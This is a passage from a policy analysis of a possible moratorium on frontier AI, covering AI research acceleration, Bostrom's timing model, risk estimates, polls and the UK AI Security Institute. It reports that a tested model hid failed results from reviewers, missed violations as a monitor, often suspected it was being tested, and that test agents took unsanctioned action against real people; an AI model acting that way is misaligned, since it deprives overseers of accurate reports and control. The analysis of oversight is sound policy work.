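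OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so some of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, an estimate based partly on Claude's own ratings.

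Those figures describe who does the work, but it is harder to find out how fast the work progresses. The best attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a wider interval of 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall conclusion and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

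A doubling is more dramatic than it sounds, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the gain, she uses a factor of 2 to 3.
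2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so by now the factor is probably nearer ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra's naive extrapolation from these figures implies superintelligence within a year.

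In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that this would lead to runaway progress. A shortage of compute for experiments hasn't stopped the doubling, but it could still become a constraint later. Some algorithms may also emerge only at larger scales of training, in which case even clever agents would make slower progress with a fixed stock of chips.

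Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that AI is advancing so quickly. Extrapolating METR's measure suggests that September's best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. His central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is only about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Part of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete. Still, real work is messier than a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this, since the three measures that showed acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

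AI is probably speeding up AI research at one or more leading companies, but whether that process will become self-reinforcing remains open. This uncertainty favours stopping early, because there would be little warning if it did. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that even OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. But if development stops early and nothing alarming happens, people may decide that the halt was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

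### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has hurt people. Flying, for example, became safer as investigators learned from crashes. But if people permanently lost control of AI, they could not apply the lesson. If such a loss is possible, developers would have to make AI safe before making it more capable, and a halt is one way to enforce that order.

The argument that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe needs an estimate of how likely that is, because a bare possibility would justify halting almost any new technology. The argument is right that the risks are asymmetric, since governments can lift an unnecessary halt but nobody can reverse an extinction. However, delay also does irreversible harm when patients die before a cure arrives.

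A more modest argument for a halt is that it would give governments time to catch up, since laws and inspectorates take years to build while AI changes in months. A bill can take two years from first draft to coming into force. If METR's trend held for that long, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold.

But governments have had more than three and a half years since the 2023 letter, and they used much of that time to hold summits. A halt that reduced news coverage of AI might also reduce the pressure to legislate. Governments could address this by making the end of the halt depend on completing the missing work, such as the certification and liability laws that the civil society groups ask for. Ministers would then have a list to finish, and companies that wanted to resume development would press them to finish it.

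### Delayed benefits

The most serious objection to a halt is that people will die while they wait for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this objection, even though his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, which will be fatal if untreated.

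His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that building it kills everyone at once. Building it then lengthens the average life if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

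which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Delay also costs some people much more than others. The old and the ill have least time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would move faster still.

One reply is that, even if all of this is true, a halt would forgo little of it in the near term. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and a new drug has to go through clinical trials whoever designs it. For that reason, Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly. A halt would still delay some science. OpenAI's mathematical results of October, for example, came from an internal model, and later models would presumably do more.

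In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom angrily attacks Bostrom's premises instead. Haggstrom is a Swedish mathematician who considers Bostrom one of the main influences on his view of AI. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work made the case for the vast number who might live later. He also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. Haggstrom thinks most people would find it absurd to gamble everyone's life for a thousand-year lifespan. He adds that Bostrom does not mention consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step.

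Bostrom says that he leaves future generations for later work and is not recommending any policy. That is fair, but a government can't set future generations aside so easily, since it already plans for people who aren't born yet when it builds flood defences or buries nuclear waste. The point about consent also seems strong, but it applies to a halt as well, because terminally ill people who would accept the gamble haven't agreed to a halt either.

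### What experts think the risk is

Opponents of a halt also object that nobody knows how large the risk is, and that governments shouldn't impose heavy burdens based on guesses. Estimates of the risk vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower scenario can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of the question evidently affected the answers.

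In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Both estimates predate the 2026 evidence on how fast AI is advancing.

Such wide disagreement calls for humility, but it doesn't make the risk small. A minister who finds the 10% and 0.38% estimates equally credible should act roughly as if the risk were 5%, because an expected-value calculation uses the average. The low estimates still matter because, if they are right, a halt can remove only a small amount of risk.

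### Research during a halt and the rush afterwards

Safety researchers may need to study dangerous models to learn how to make them safe. If so, a halt that begins before those models exist would waste much of the extra time it provides.

Bostrom builds this into a more elaborate model, in which safety improves at a moderate rate before AGI exists. Once researchers have AGI, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI makes the related point that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but cautions that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue.

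Researchers are far from finished with the models they already have, and if Hilton's figure is even roughly right, a halt at today's frontier would still leave them plenty to study. Bostrom's reasoning also supports a halt at some point, and the dispute is over whether that point has arrived. He wrote before METR's assessment, and systems that already do much of the research at a leading lab seem to fit the late stage at which he thinks a pause is most valuable.

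Chips and ideas might accumulate during a halt. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, two years of continued research would make the same amount of computing power eight times as effective for training, even without new hardware. When the halt ended, developers could make in one step the progress that would otherwise have come gradually, with no chance to learn from the models in between.

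A halt might also tighten the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a two-year pause that everyone respects, during which the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to under 6. A smaller lead gives the leader less room to be careful.

Governments could reduce the rush after a halt by raising the compute limit in steps instead of removing it all at once. They could also restrict research and chip production during the halt. If Davidson is right that some algorithms emerge only at larger scales, fewer of them would accumulate while nobody was scaling up. The risk of a rush is therefore mainly an objection to how a halt might end, and it would be decisive only against a halt with no plan for ending it.

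### Power and permanence

Whoever enforces a halt must know where the powerful chips are and have authority to inspect them. Bostrom lists the growth of a strong control apparatus and a drift towards totalitarian government among the ways a pause could do more harm than good. An exemption for national security would add another danger by moving AI work from companies into the military, where the public would see less of it.

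How much enforcement threatens liberty depends greatly on the threshold. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would pose little threat, but a limit of 16 chips, as in the MIRI treaty, could bring inspectors into small firms and universities. Supporters can also reply that going without a halt would concentrate power too, since a company or state that alone controlled superintelligence would have more power than any inspectorate. This reply is much stronger for people who expect superintelligence soon.

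Temporary measures tend to last, and Bostrom offers an explanation. The people who decide are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they personally benefit from waiting. When the date for resuming comes, a new group in the same position is in charge, and they postpone again. Competition normally prevents this, but a worldwide halt would remove it.

A fixed expiry date, with a fresh agreement required for any extension, would counter the drift. Bostrom himself considers limited agreements less dangerous, and mentions one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a finite period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. But the halt would then end on schedule even if nothing had become safer. Drafters have to choose whether the default risks resuming too soon or never resuming. For a first halt of a year or two, expiry seems the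 better default, because the harm from a needless halt grows with every extension and the parties can still renew if the danger is plain.

### How much safety must a year of delay buy?

Several of these disputes come down to one quantity, the amount by which the chance of catastrophe must fall each year for a delay to be worth its cost. Bostrom's basic timing model supplies it. The assumptions are:

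- If superintelligence arrives now, it kills everyone with probability p.
- Until it arrives, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year.
- After a success they die at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400, or about 0.07%, a year.
- Only people alive today count, and every year of life counts equally.

A year's wait costs m₀ × (1 − p), the share of people who die during the wait and would have survived had superintelligence come at once. Against that, everyone gets a year of ordinary life before the gamble, which is worth one year in 1,400, or m₁. Delay therefore pays if the chance of catastrophe falls each year by more than

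**m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁**

For p = 20%, this is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007 = 0.0193, so the risk would have to fall by about 1.9 percentage points in the first year, from 20% to roughly 18%.

Other assumptions give different answers. If people discount future years at a rate ρ, and life after success is q times as good, the formula becomes (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p) − (m₁ + ρ)/q. Each row in the table changes only the assumptions listed in that row.

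| Assumption | Fall in risk needed per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base case, p = 20% | 1.9 |
| p = 5% | 2.3 |
| p = 50% | 1.2 |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 1.3 |
| Discounted at 3%, and life after success twice as good | 2.9 |
| Life expectancy after success of 60 years, not 1,400 | 0.3 |
| Today's actual death rate | 0.5 |
| Humanity's whole future counts | 0.08 |

The row for the actual death rate corrects the model's assumption that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but at 170,000 a day the actual number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the world's population. People have 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths fall late in that period. Bostrom's basic model therefore overstates the deaths during a short halt more than threefold.

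The last row uses the reasoning in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). If all future generations count, a delay of a few years matters little in itself, and its main drawback is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The table sets that chance at 0.1% a year, purely for illustration. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational, even on this view, to accept an AI risk of a few per cent rather than wait.

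How long a halt should last depends partly on how quickly safety work lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for a starting risk of 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero. At 10% it is about eight months, and at 50% it is 2.6 years.

Other modellers are far more hopeful about a pause. In an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. It does so by lowering the cumulative hazard H, the total danger over time, from 1.386 to 0.511, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance is 80% if developers race and 6.7% if they all pause for two years. The chance with a pause rises to 26.1% if the rapid phase of AI development would last 36 months at full speed instead of 18. The modellers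 chose the starting hazards, so none of these figures is a measurement.

The required fall in risk in the table never exceeds 3 points a year, while the assumed fall ranges from 0 to 35 points. Over most of that range, the result therefore depends more on the rate of safety progress during the halt than on the starting risk or even the value of future generations. Someone who expects no safety progress during a halt should reject it even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, if only people alive today count and all their years count equally. Someone who expects the risk to fall by a tenth each year should accept a short halt at a 20% risk.

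The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is an exception. Research can't take 1.9 percentage points off a risk that small, so a halt fails the base case. It could still pass if the calculation counted humanity's whole future, because removing about a quarter of the risk each year would then be enough.

Nobody has measured how much a year-long halt would improve safety, but an official who receives a proposal can at least ask who would do the safety research, on which models and with whose money. A proposal that stops the labs' work without funding safety research elsewhere falls towards the low end of the range of possible safety benefits.

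### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities in both main parties chose "too fast". AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruits respondents at random from American households, so its samples are more reliable than those of polls that anyone can join.

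The British evidence is older. In January 2025, YouGov polled about 2,300 adults in Great Britain for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI. Sixty per cent favoured such a ban, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Neither result shows support for a moratorium on frontier AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want testing, pacing or a full stop, which range from level 1 to level 5 on the scale of government positions. A ban on smarter-than-human AI is closer to a moratorium, but it would prohibit systems that respondents had to imagine. The questions also include no trade-offs, and people can dislike where a technology is going without being ready to give anything up. *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) quotes the New Zealand computer scientist Andrew Lensen as saying that his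 compatriots are among the heaviest users of AI and also among the most distrustful of it.

A poll can't establish how dangerous AI is either, since most respondents know less about that than the experts who disagree so widely. Polls are better evidence about consent. If Haggstrom is right that developers need the public's agreement before they risk everyone's life, polls in two countries suggest that they don't have it. A minister can also cite the American figure against anyone who claims that voters want faster AI. To learn whether voters want a halt, a pollster would have to tell them what they would give up, for example by asking whether they would accept new medicines arriving two years later in return for a stated fall in the chance of catastrophe.

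## Using the evidence of an AI safety institute

Most of the evidence on how fast AI is advancing comes from the companies that build it, so a minister may reasonably want a second source. An AI safety institute can be one, because its staff test the models themselves. The UK's AISI had tested more than 30 models by January 2026. It advises developers and ministers, who don't have to take its advice.

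### From access to advice

AISI has no right to demand models, so developers provide them by voluntary agreement. This fits the institute's origins in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Good access includes much more than the ability to use a model. Burges Salmon, a law firm, describes joint work in which the UK and US institutes also received documentation, internal tools and details of the safeguards.

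The AI Security Institute's first published results, from April 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action. In a capability test, staff give the model a task and some tools, such as a command line, and count how often it succeeds over many runs. They try hard to get its best performance, because a half-hearted attempt would make a dangerous model look harmless. In a safeguard test, they try to make the model answer requests it should refuse. By the time the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up its first two years of testing, staff had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested.

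The developer and the British government see the results, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) also briefs policymakers in allied countries, but the public sees only a selection. AISI withholds details of its work on dangerous biology and chemistry, so outsiders often can't check how worrying a particular result was.

When a result is bad, AISI tells the developer, who decides what to do. This often works. Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards after the two institutes had attacked them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. If a developer ignored a finding, AISI could only warn ministers, who would also have little power to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack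 of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

When the institute dropped "Safety" from its name on 14 February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or free speech. AISI has continued to work on loss of control of AI despite the change. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

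### When access fails

Voluntary access has failed more than once. In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that a committee of MPs was concerned about claims that AISI could not get some models before release, despite companies' agreement at the Bletchley summit. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model.

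Even seventeen days could easily cover the whole period between the end of a model's training and its release. The episode also shows that the companies' goodwill isn't enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a government's claim to see a model first from the access that independent evaluators need. AISI considers itself an evaluator, but Washington sees it as part of a foreign government.

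A British law requiring access would help less than its supporters hope, because an American company given conflicting instructions by London and Washington would probably obey Washington. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a company that refused would at least lose its British sales. Models with openly published weights are easier to test, since AISI can download them without asking anyone.

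### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most important statement so far is a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, from its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. Burnham had it published the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, briefed him mainly on the use of AI to build AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the central passages, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

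- Companies already use AI to develop new models. Besides Anthropic's figure of 26% of research and development led by AI, there is an estimate from OpenAI that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.
- There are "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.
- There is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would keep more capable systems safe.
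- Development could therefore pass increasingly to AI systems, and speed up, while people become less able to monitor those systems.

De Zoete and Burnikell describe themselves as "highly uncertain", but they think that, if nothing changes, AI could gain new abilities more quickly than people learn to oversee and control it.

The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods. A year earlier, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had similarly found that it was often uncertain how well existing measures prevent harm.

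Faisal also gives results from AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When asked to check transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the written reasoning. The higher miss rate matters because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models, and a monitor is not much use if it overlooks violations that come with a plausible explanation.

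Neither Faisal nor the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the letter called for a halt. Other recent advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is about engineering practice and evidence. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out controls that developers urgently need, but AISI made clear that it was not trying to make them compulsory. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, covered what developers could do about automated research and what information would help governments follow it. Campaigners and ministers would therefore be wrong to cite AISI as either supporting or opposing a moratorium.

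Headlines have already exaggerated the letter. Faisal's headline describes AI as outpacing oversight now, whereas de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that it *could*. Burnham warned that the *development* of AI might soon involve little or no human input, but Woollacott's (2026) headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, refers to AI *operating* without control, which is a different and more frightening claim. Burnham himself said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", but AISI's primer gives reasons why automated research could slow down as well as speed up.

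"No known methods for ensuring" means only that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour. Most models do what their developers intend most of the time, but whether that is good enough depends on what the model is doing.

### Showing that AI has reached a danger level

If a moratorium begins only when a danger sign appears, someone has to confirm that the sign has appeared. This is the part of a moratorium that AISI is best equipped for. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that many other countries wanted to learn from its work.

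An AI safety institute can report with confidence that a model has a dangerous capability, but a report that it doesn't deserves less weight. A model that breaks into a test network can break into similar networks, but one that fails may still be capable of it if the testers prompted it poorly or the model held back. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, according to Faisal.

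AISI also has no agreed threshold to test models against. The first gap on the MPs' list is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or levels of risk. A government could set a threshold in advance, for example by agreeing that a halt begins when a model completes a specified simulated attack in half of its attempts. Otherwise ministers will decide what counts as dangerous after they have seen the result, while the companies lobby them.

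The danger described in the letter is even harder to test for, because it arises inside companies, before release. To know how far AI has taken over AI research, an institute would need records of who does what in the lab, how much computing power they use and how often people overrule the AI. AISI can ask for these records but cannot require companies to provide them, and a company that agrees may still withhold the best evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

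### Checking that developers have stopped

An institute like AISI could do little to detect violations of a halt on training. The halt concerns models that don't exist yet, and a developer that secretly trained one would be unlikely to send it to a government laboratory for testing. AISI's staff might notice that a product had improved suspiciously quickly, but post-training could explain the improvement, and they would have no right to investigate further.

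Inspecting chips and data centres takes different skills and, above all, legal authority in the country where they are located. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Even a much more powerful AISI could not inspect their sites without those governments' consent.

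AISI could help invent the tools for verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it make this one of its big research projects, together with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The idea is sensible, but the 17 days in September weaken it somewhat, because China might question the independence of a broker whose access depends on the White House.

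### Judging when development can safely resume

The most promising tool here is a safety case, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. The developer has to make the argument and supply the evidence, and reviewers look for flaws, as in many dangerous industries. AISI began sketching safety cases for future AI systems in 2024, so it would at least know what to ask developers for.

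Testing alone can't supply the evidence. Suppose a model fails badly in a fraction r of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n clean runs a tester can say with 95% confidence only that

**r < 3/n**

Three thousand test runs without a bad failure would put the failure rate below one in a thousand. If people then gave the model a million tasks a day, the test results would still be consistent with up to a thousand bad failures a day. The institute would need three million clean runs to put the rate below one in a million. These estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in use as in a test, which is doubtful for a model that usually suspects it is being tested.

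A safety case would therefore have to rest partly on understanding why the model behaves well, and de Zoete and Burnikell argue that nobody yet has reliable methods for that. A moratorium on more capable systems that lasted until AISI certified them as safe would have no foreseeable end. AISI might also refuse to certify them. It stated in February 2024, when describing its approach to evaluations, that it did not aim to declare any system safe.

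A more workable condition would cover one limited step beyond the present frontier at a time. The institute would assess the developer's case for that step, and ministers would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The MPs are surely right that this decision belongs to a government answerable to Parliament. Testers can estimate that a risk is one in a thousand, but they have no special expertise in whether the public should bear it.

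### Does having an institute make a moratorium unnecessary?

British ministers have cited AISI when rejecting a moratorium, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. If testers find dangers before release and developers then fix them, a general halt would stop a lot of harmless work for no gain. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan describes the institute's work in terms of finding and fixing dangers before release.

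The argument is right for flaws that developers know how to repair, such as a leaky safeguard. It fails when nobody knows the repair, which AISI's own directors say is the case for keeping more capable models under control. It also depends on somebody being able to act on a warning. Ritchie objects in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but cannot compel it to.

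Ministers could strengthen their case against a moratorium by taking the power to block individual models on AISI's evidence. This might achieve a good part of a moratorium's purpose with much less disruption, at least for models sold in Britain. Until ministers have that power, AISI can only warn, which makes it a weak reason for rejecting a moratorium.

### Do its findings oblige a government to support one?

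Even if a government's own experts say that nobody can ensure the safety of more capable AI, the conclusion that the government must try to stop people building it needs at least two further premises. One is that a halt would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the other is that enough countries would take part. AISI's expertise covers part of the first and almost none of the second. Someone could agree with the whole letter and still expect a halt to fail because safety research would stall or China would keep building more capable AI.

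An older argument compares AI with other products. After AISI defeated most of one model's safeguards with publicly available tricks, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that failed safety tests would lead to a recall in any other industry. The complaint seems fair, but a recall removes a faulty product from the market and leaves the manufacturer free to design the next one. The comparison therefore supports a power to withdraw models more than it supports a moratorium.

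The letter does oblige a government that publishes such a warning and still decides against a halt to say what it will do instead and which finding would change its mind. If no test result could change its mind, the institute's evidence plays no part in the decision.

### Whether a research partner should also regulate

ControlAI proposes making AISI an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards, which it now lacks, and notes that the government had already promised to put it on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also wants AISI to be independent, but warns that developers would stop trusting it as a technical body if it became a regulator.

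The worry about trust is serious. A company will show its weak points more readily to a researcher who wants to help fix them than to an inspector who can fine it. But the AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and even if everyone behaved perfectly, it would look bad for the same staff to work with a company on safety methods and then decide whether those methods were good enough for it to resume training.

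AISI also answers to few people. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September 2026, MPs complained that it had left a request to meet them unconfirmed for almost two months, which a regulator could hardly do without consequences. AISI has also experienced the problems it studies. Its *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of its own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July.

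It is probably best to split the work. A law would give AISI a right of access, including to models that companies use only internally, and a separate regulator, which the MPs' committee has also proposed, would act on AISI's findings. Aviation similarly has investigators who establish the causes of accidents and a different authority that can ground aircraft. Companies would still be more guarded than they are now, because they would know the findings were going to a regulator, but that seems acceptable if it means somebody can act on them.

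### Other countries' institutes

No government in the table has given its institute the power to stop a model.

| Institute | Legal basis | Access to models | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Part of a government department, no statute of its own | Voluntary | Advises developers and ministers |
| United States | Centre within the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | Advises, but the department has other powers |
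| Canada | Federal research programme, launched in 2024 | By agreement | Advises |
| Australia | Part of the industry department, set up in 2026 | By agreement | Advises ministers and existing regulators |
| Singapore | University research centre that the government designated in 2024 | By agreement | Advises |

The American AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is apparently the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" that the UK's AI Security Institute mentioned as a partner in October 2026. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

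AI safety institutes are much alike, but the United States differs in the authority held by the rest of its government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that they were offline worldwide for 18 days. The UK has no comparable power over a frontier developer. An official comparing institutes should therefore look at what the rest of the government can do with a finding.

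The institutes also work together through an international network, which first met in November 2024 and which AISI has coordinated since December 2025. The members compare testing methods, which matters for a moratorium because states are more likely to believe a danger sign that several institutes have confirmed. AISI also has its own agreements, including one in 2026 with the Australian institute. But the network has no power to inspect or order anything, and China was not among its founding members. If the United States and China agreed to halt together, they would need testers whom both trusted, which the network as founded could not provide.

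## Comparing a call with stated policy: the United Kingdom

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" on AI. Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. The two statements are consistent, since a government can fear a technology and still decline to restrain it, but neither settles whether Britain would support an international moratorium.

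### Collecting the record

A government rarely states its whole position in one document. On 30 November alone, Burnham set out his position in oral evidence to the Liaison Committee (the MPs who chair Commons select committees), in a Downing Street press release and in a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

Only ministers' statements count as government policy. These include what they say on television, but a written answer is more reliable evidence because officials check the wording first. The Dumfries House Principles, which came out of a summit King Charles hosted on 4 December, are not government policy unless ministers adopt them.

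It helps to note each statement's date, its exact words and the question the speaker was answering. A statement conflicts with a moratorium if the government could not keep to both. An invented example is "We will train the world's most capable model in Britain by 2028". A statement is compatible with a moratorium if it commits the government to something a moratorium would also need, such as outside inspection of developers. Often the minister has avoided the subject, and then the right entry is "silent". Silence is not evidence of refusal or of openness, though campaigners tend to read it as the first and diplomats may read it as the second.

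Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026. The previous government was also Labour, but its ministers' statements are better evidence of where the policy began than of where it is now.

### A promise of binding rules

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. This position, which a moratorium would not have contradicted, was level 1 on the six-level scale because ministers were proposing rules on how companies build such models, not on whether they may build them.

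No bill appeared. In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones complained that there had been neither a consultation nor a draft (Hansard, 2026). Ten days earlier, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, had declined to speculate about future legislation in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. On 3 February a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully, so as to keep the country competitive (Hansard, 2026). By 16 July, the government's promise of two years earlier to bind the most powerful developers had given way to a bill to help the economy grow. When a peer asked about AI legislation that day, the minister's answer included a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief.

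### The Lords debate of 29 January 2026

With support from ControlAI, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath secured a short debate on what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. His question was narrower than the civil society call of September 2026, which covers frontier AI in general.

Hunt argued that the companies are racing because each feels compelled to move faster than its competitors, so only an agreement between states could stop them. He reminded peers who thought the times too hostile for treaties that governments had made arms agreements during the Cold War. He also thought Britain would gain by moving early, as it had when the Warnock committee proposed limits on embryo research before scientists could reach them. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just said he would advocate a pause if other companies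 and countries followed suit.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, objected that regulation works only if the whole world follows it. He argued that North Korea built nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligent AI would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. If the first to build it wins everything, he would rather the winner be the West than North Korea or al-Qaeda.

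This objection is weaker than it sounds. Markham was attacking a "one-sided moratorium", and Hunt had asked about an international one. Training a frontier model also costs far more than a terrorist group can afford at present. Markham may be right in the longer run, though, since better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, said that after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute he believed a moratorium would be unenforceable. He had only four minutes to speak and gave no reasons. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, including whether to give AISI legal powers. His belief that there was time for all this now looks mistaken. He placed general AI on the lowest of five levels of ability, but ten months later AISI's directors warned the prime minister that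 it might escape human control.

Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI development while Donald Trump was president.

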